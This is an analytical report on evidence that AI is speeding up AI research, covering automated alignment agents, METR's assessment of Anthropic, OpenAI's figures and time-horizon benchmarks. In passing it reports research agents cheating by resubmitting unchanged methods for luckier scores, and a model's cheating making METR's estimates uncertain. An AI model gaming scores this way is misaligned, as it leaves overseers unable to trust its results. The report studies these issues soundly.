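For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than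 it really was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. A separate experiment tested more directly whether the agents needed human guidance. Agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores.

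The same team also tried something closer to recursive self-improvement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% may be inflated. The audit also measured behaviour, not capability, so the result doesn't show that a weaker AI can make a stronger one more capable. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the model that acted as the researcher.

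### Clear scores and judgement

Since both teams used Claude Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. In the alignment experiment, the agents received a score after every attempt and could use it to decide which methods to keep. Agents can get far with mostly mediocre ideas if they have a reliable way to pick out the good ones. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents had to work out for themselves whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was flawed.

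Anthropic tests each of its own new models on a task where success is even easier to check. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

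This is very fast progress on a real part of AI research. But the figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was. It doesn't mean Anthropic can train its leading models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have presumably already made the obvious improvements to the code that trains them.

A clear score can also miss part of what people want. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check AI solutions to real software problems. METR found in March 2026, according to its *Notes*, that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the recent agents' solutions that pass these tests. Agents also sometimes pursue the score itself. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

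Without a clear score, people may not notice when the agents fail. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that this applies to alignment research, where many important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Errors can escape both the agents and the people who check their work, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result.

The gap between the two kinds of task may not last. The AI reviewer that rejected every draft in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the same flaws as the human experts. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use its verdicts to train better research agents, much as they already train agents on tasks with clear scores. The experiment couldn't test whether AI can do this, because the human experts also rejected both papers, so an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have looked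 just as accurate.

### What people learn when AI helps

If agents do the engineering and people supply the judgement, those people need to understand the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. This study also came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but the assistant tested was GPT-4o, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

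In one experiment, researchers asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had at most 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

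Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% across the approaches that involved asking for explanations or asking about concepts, and from 24% to 39% across those that relied on the assistant to write or fix the code. But people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have done well because they were keener to learn.

The trial measured what people took in during one short session with an unfamiliar tool, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up within a week. It is also very weak evidence about whether a laboratory that relies on AI for years will run short of skilled researchers. The trial used GPT-4o, an older chat assistant, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar loss of understanding, and a gain in productivity, with coding agents.

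### From one task to a whole company

The time AI saves on a single task can differ greatly from its effect on a company's output. Suppose a programmer takes 119 minutes on a task with AI instead of 100 without it, but has agents working on two tasks at once. Both tasks are then done in 119 minutes instead of 200, so output per hour rises by about two-thirds even though each task takes 19% longer.

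An experiment can also make AI look more useful than it is. Some programmers told METR that when they had agents, they chose different tasks that were better suited to AI. If those tasks matter less, a company could complete far more of them without making much more progress.

Compute also limits how far the results carry over. The roughly 150 attempts in the alignment experiment needed a total of about 75 hours of training on one chip. If each attempt took a week on a company's largest cluster, the same search would last nearly three years. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

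How much agents could speed up the leading companies also depends on which kind of task drives progress there. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that progress depends on open-ended research. Agents with poor judgement could still speed a company up a great deal if most of its progress comes from steadily improving well-defined scores. But if most of it comes from a few good decisions about what to try, the two rejected papers are the better guide to how much agents would help.

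A trial could get closer to measuring how AI affects a company's pace by assigning AI to people rather than tasks, so that each person always or never works with it. METR is considering this design but expects even more people to refuse to take part. An AI company that tried it would also have to slow down some of its researchers while its rivals did not.

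## Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Without a trial like that, the best evidence about a whole company's pace comes from comparing its recent progress with its past progress, using records that only the company has. METR worked with such records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

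METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees had contributed to progress. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases declined to provide data. But it also shared more than it and METR had first planned, as METR acknowledges in a passage quoted in HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*.

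### Twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR is less sure about messier work.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Epoch's method and adds Anthropic's own tests. According to *epoch ai*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published documents, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a score on the public index.

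To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen point and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. For the period since October 2025, METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as it previously made in two.

The ratio depends a great deal on which earlier model marks the bend. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic got ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 by varying that choice, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page of the same notes. METR also analysed its data in other ways and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. All of these estimates are above 1, which is decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up. The lowest is barely above 1, so the evidence for a full doubling is weaker.

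When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be misleading instead.

How much a company's progress appears to have sped up depends heavily on its earlier scores. Suppose a hypothetical company's index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the early models were better than their scores suggested, and the true early rise was 13.5 points a year, the ratio is only 1.4, even though recent progress is the same. METR itself lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

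Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration by 0.2, while including other companies' models moved it by 0.5. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

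Counting unreleased models can also mislead if they appear only at the recent end of a chart. Suppose a company's models improve at a steady rate, and each is released six months after its training ends. If a chart dates older models by their release but the newest by the end of training, its final year will show 18 months of progress, making steady improvement look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. METR's data did include an unreleased model from 2022, but readers can't check whether METR and Anthropic treated the earlier and recent periods alike.

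Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain, and METR notes that saturation has increased. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and so may overstate general progress, but it saw signs that the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

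METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause, but better ideas from people, more staff and more compute for experiments could all have contributed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled, an 80% share means that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this attribution, so outsiders have much less evidence for it than for the acceleration itself.

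Staff told METR that most of the help comes from AI assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. METR found a more basic error in the earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

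Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the uplift from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before 2025 and that the code is no wordier. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

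METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and saw no sign of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, compute for training or experiments, or data. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. The finding is still some evidence, because METR had expected diminishing returns and the need for more compute to make a large acceleration difficult. Other informed observers had also expected less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

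### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to state its highest-level conclusions freely.

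Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

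Critics reply that the public can't test the conclusion. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that readers "got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. METR concedes much of the criticism. It says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that even people who saw the hidden evidence were unsure how to fit it together.

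McCandlish's argument justifies hiding the methods that made Anthropic faster. It is a weaker reason to hide every aggregate number, since an estimate of how much faster another company's software is improving teaches a rival little about how to train a model. Still, some aggregates could reveal which part of training has improved most. Lawmakers or a second team of evaluators could read the evidence in private, which would give the public a check on METR's judgement without revealing the methods publicly.

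A second METR publication from the same day allows a rare comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97.

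METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the wording "not yet" suggested that Anthropic was clearly on the safer side of the line. Here the company's public account erred by understating progress, the opposite of the exaggeration that some people worry about from AI companies.

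METR has ties to the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations and took no payment for this work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR says it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

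These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't clearly point towards exaggeration, because a company may want to look both fast to investors and safe to regulators. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. That analysis could show which of METR's conclusions Anthropic accepts, but it would not be an independent check unless outsiders could also examine the data.

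### How much the AI does without people

On 6 September and 18 November 2026, OpenAI published reports on how AI is speeding up the company's research. On research tasks that take a person two to four hours, its AI's unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46%. Success varied widely from task to task, and OpenAI credited people with most of the core ideas.

Doubling the AI's success rate doesn't necessarily double research speed. Suppose every task takes a person three hours, and they always let the AI try first, check the result for half an hour, and do the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. At 23% success, the average task takes the person about 2.8 hours, a speed-up of 7%. At 46%, it takes about 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 42%. The gain grows faster than the success rate because checking takes half an hour per task at either rate. Real gains could be larger, since a failed attempt may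 still contain useful work, or smaller, if errors get past the check.

Anthropic has a similar index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

An AI rater could favour work by AI, or miss how much a person had contributed before the recorded work began. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, but the trend could also be distorted if a newer model, or one with new instructions, rated the later work. The direction of the change is plausible because the jump is large and METR's interviews also point to a growing role for AI, but the precise figure is less reliable.

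If Claude led 26% of the work, and people did the other 74% at their old speed and spent no time on Claude's share, output per person would rise by a factor of only about 1.35. Any much larger increase has to come from Claude helping with the work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the researcher Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was. The two rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that it is harder, since the agents were good at the engineering but poor at deciding what to try. OpenAI's finding about core ideas fits the same pattern. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI nevertheless says that it is "making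 strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why the two companies' figures differ

OpenAI also has an internal version of the capabilities index, on which its models improve by 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch's public index. The ratio is about 1.17, far below METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

The two ratios measure different things, however. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's two numbers compare OpenAI with the best public models from any company. If OpenAI used to be slower than the public frontier, it could have doubled its pace and still be only slightly faster now. It could also have been improving by 16.4 points a year all along.

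The baseline therefore explains at least part of the difference. A company that starts behind and catches up will show more acceleration than the industry overall, because its recent progress is compared with a slower past. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, which is much closer to OpenAI's figure.

Unreleased models probably explain less. OpenAI may have left out all of its own, but leaving them out at Anthropic raised the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9. Differences between the companies' tests could matter more, because Anthropic built its index mostly from private benchmarks, and a point on one company's internal scale may not equal a point on another's.

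Anthropic may also have sped up more than OpenAI. The numbers are consistent with that but don't establish it, because 1.17 lies within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got from different analyses of Anthropic alone. The fairest comparison would calculate both companies' ratios with the same tests, the same dates and all their internal models. For now, the two companies' figures agree more on the direction of change than on its size.

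### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled a company's overall progress, it must have sped up the people there by much more, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to calculate how much AI has sped people up, in three steps.

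The first step separates algorithmic progress from training compute. If each normally doubles twice a year, overall capability, measured in terms of compute, doubles four times a year. To reach eight doublings while training compute still supplies two, algorithms have to supply six, three times the normal number. If training compute normally supplies only one doubling for every two from algorithms, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

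The second step converts algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that they are exactly between substitutes and complements. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine.

The third step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more research effort just to maintain the faster pace. Its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold, and stresses that it is very uncertain. She means that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many researchers.

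The result depends mostly on the second step. The table shows how much faster people would have to work under different assumptions if experiment compute kept growing at its old rate.

| How labour and experiment compute combine | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
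| Equal weight, as Cotra assumes | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 8 | 27 |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | no uplift is enough | no uplift is enough |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, which would favour the fourth row. Faster growth in experiment compute would have the opposite effect. If Anthropic had twice as much as the old trend implied, Cotra's 4 and 9 would fall to 2 and 4.5. METR said confidently that compute was not the cause, but it was referring to training compute.

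The last row can also be read in reverse. If AI did make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast with no unusual growth in experiment compute, labour and compute can't be such strong complements. METR's finding would then be direct evidence against one of the main reasons to expect AI research to stall. But this conclusion depends on the 80% attribution, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that attribution.

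The third step is also sensitive. In the middle of Cotra's range, algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast and the initial uplift is about 6. If software efficiency used to triple each year and r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, the uplift needed to hold the new pace reaches 11 after two months, 19 after four, and about 170 after a year. Nobody at Anthropic claims an uplift near 170. On these assumptions, AI can't have been driving the whole acceleration since October 2025, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered a great deal at first.

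Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift in the staff polls. This agreement only weakly supports either number. Under plausible assumptions, her method gives answers from about 3 to 27 before allowing for diminishing returns, so it could have matched a poll result of 5 or 20 just as well. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figure would be 8, which would also seem to agree with her estimate. The two numbers also aren't fully independent, because METR cites the surveys as consistent with its finding that AI has doubled the pace.

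The polls also cover only employees using the most capable internal model, but Cotra's figure has to apply to all the research labour that moves the company forward, including the slowest steps. If half of that labour became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the total speed-up would be less than twofold.

Cotra's calculation is relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the faster progress to AI. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. That is reasonable given METR's central estimate, but the policy compares progress with the fastest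 earlier period, and METR suspects that its own baseline period was unusually slow.

She also suggests that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main published measurement can't show compounding, because it fits one straight line to the period before October 2025 and a steeper one to the period after. Those two lines would describe a single jump in speed just as well as the start of runaway acceleration. The rise in the staff polls from about sixfold to twelvefold doesn't settle whether the acceleration is compounding either. In the example with r = 1, the uplift has to triple every four months just to maintain the faster pace, so a doubling over a few months could be only enough to do that.

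## Public benchmarks and output in ordinary work

METR could compare Anthropic's unreleased models with its older ones. Outsiders have to rely on released models, the figures companies choose to publish, and the code ordinary programmers write. This evidence arrives later, but more people can check it, and it covers the industry rather than one company.

### The public capabilities index

The clearest acceleration in the public record began in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising 90% faster in April of that year, and METR's time horizons started growing 40% faster in October. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies were also making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises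 tasks and is rewarded for success. AI could do little research on its own at the time, so the acceleration was probably due mostly to the people who developed these methods. Progress can therefore speed up sharply without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

Since then, the index has risen in a nearly straight line. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

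Epoch also publishes each model's score, so anyone can look for the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The table uses the release dates of three Anthropic models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5) because the first two dates are close to the start and end of METR's baseline period.

| Best released model | 29 Feb 2024 | 29 Sept 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Ratio |
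|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9, then 22.4 | 1.7 |
| From any company | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8, then 18.0 | 1.2 |

Public benchmarks show Anthropic's acceleration, but the industry's is much smaller. Anthropic fell 3 points behind OpenAI during the first period and took the lead in the second, which explains most of the difference between the two rows. Both ratios are also higher because the second period ends on the day of a new record. No released model had beaten Fable 5 by late July, and extending the second period to then lowers the ratios to 1.5 and 1.0.

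The public data rule out a large change in pace across the industry. If the overall pace had doubled in September 2025, the best score would have reached about 171 by June, which is above Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8).

Companies have released several stronger models since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both companies' models on a test of business workflows. The models are still improving, but a jump between two versions on one new benchmark can't show whether the pace has changed.

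### Time horizons reach their ceiling

METR's time horizons have grown faster in recent years. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which amounts to tenfold growth over a year, compared with 17-fold for a doubling time of 89 days.

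METR also found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve for models released up to March 2025. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date, like the explosive versions of the growth models. The better exponential fit is evidence against runaway growth in those years, but the data predate the acceleration at Anthropic.

By then, METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* described the expanded set, only weeks old, as "nearly saturated". Of the set's 228 tasks, five take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs many tasks that are shorter than the horizon and many that are longer. With only five tasks in the longest range, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

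Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. At one doubling every 89 days, that range covers more than a year of progress. Lee had already pointed out in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

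Nathan Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too artificial, since they involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These criticisms cast more doubt on the absolute task lengths than on the trend. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, the doubling time would stay the same. But the trend would also be misleading if AI were improving more slowly at realistic tasks than at artificial ones.

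METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The earlier estimate was 89 days, but because the tasks have changed, the update doesn't show whether growth has slowed or sped up again.

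The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This suggests that AI is still a weak judge in at least one field without checkable answers, which matters for the idea that companies could use its verdicts to train better research agents. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the experiment with the two rejected NeurIPS papers, said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

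Agents have also made slow progress on one clearly scored public research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 at an assumed wage, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then let six models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while the same money would have bought about 4% from people. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

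### Naam's comparison with real work

If benchmark tasks are unrealistic, one alternative is to look at what staff at AI companies ask AI to do. Naam does this in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data from OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

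Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's multiples imply benchmark horizons of about 6 and 9 hours, but the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps shrink to 27-fold and 15-fold, although the comparison then uses an older model.

A larger part of the gaps may come from who does the task. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume someone who knows the project well, this difference alone could reduce Naam's gaps to about fourfold and threefold, which would make the short horizons in real work much less surprising.

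Naam's claim about the trend matters more, because exponential growth would soon close a fixed gap. Google published data for only one period, so the evidence for a trend comes from OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success rates rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each range, gives rough horizons for both months.

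| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's horizon would have grown about 3.9-fold over the same seven months. Naam is therefore right that the gap widened, by a factor of about three at an 80% success rate but only 1.5 at 50%. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of two to eight hours, although the October one matches Naam's.

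An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible requests. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%. Naam allows for such requests and says his conclusions hardly change, but a small error in that allowance could shift the 80% horizon substantially.

Staff may also hand over harder work as the models improve. OpenAI warns that such changes could affect its figures, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose an agent's success rises from 60% to 80% on easy three-hour tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If the share of hard tasks also rises from a quarter to three quarters, average success stays at 50% even though the agent has improved on both kinds of task.

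The bias could also overstate progress, if staff learn which tasks suit the agents and give them more of those. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A shift towards monitoring would raise the average success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI could largely resolve this uncertainty by having each new model repeat a fixed sample of old tasks.

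Agents that often fail can still be useful. iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time, three independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. The actual gain is smaller because attempts at the same task tend to fail together, and someone has to work out which attempt succeeded. METR found that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

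OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, the agents multiply each person's value by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and the answer might be lower because losing colleagues hurts a team in ways besides lost work. Still, 1.7 is far below the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's staff polls, and differences between the questions probably explain as much of that gap as differences between the agents.

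Patel has heard a simpler version of the sceptical case from a reader who uses AI at work and doesn't see dramatic gains. Patel agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything in the economy. But because he thinks results in AI research are easy to check, he expects AI to improve quickly there and then become more capable in general. This is a reasonable answer to an ordinary office worker but a weaker one to Naam, whose OpenAI data come from AI research itself.

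### From more code to more software

Ordinary programmers have greatly increased their output. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) had reached 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Arithmetic can reconcile the last two numbers. A rise of 180% means coding goes 2.8 times as fast. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, review, testing and other work took the remaining 64%. If only the coding speeds up, it takes about 13% of the original release time, and the whole release takes 77%. A team can then produce 1.3 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 1.56 times as many.

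These numbers could have other explanations. Each release might contain more improvements than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Programmers might also be making more changes of less value. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass automatic tests, which suggests that some of the extra code creates more work for reviewers.

By the same arithmetic, if review and testing took 44% of the original time and also became 2.8 times as fast, the team could produce 2.1 times as many releases. A gain of 30% today is therefore a poor guide to the gain once AI speeds up other steps too. The 30% figure also doesn't apply directly to AI companies, because their work includes long training runs, which AI can't easily shorten and ordinary software teams don't have.

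### How soon outsiders would notice a loop

Suppose progress inside every leading company doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, and each company released its models six months after training them. Epoch's interval for a new model extends about 3 points on each side. The extra progress would exceed that margin after two or three months, so outsiders would notice about nine months after the change. A doubling that began in July 2026 would become clear around spring 2027. A company that kept its best models to itself could hide the change for longer.

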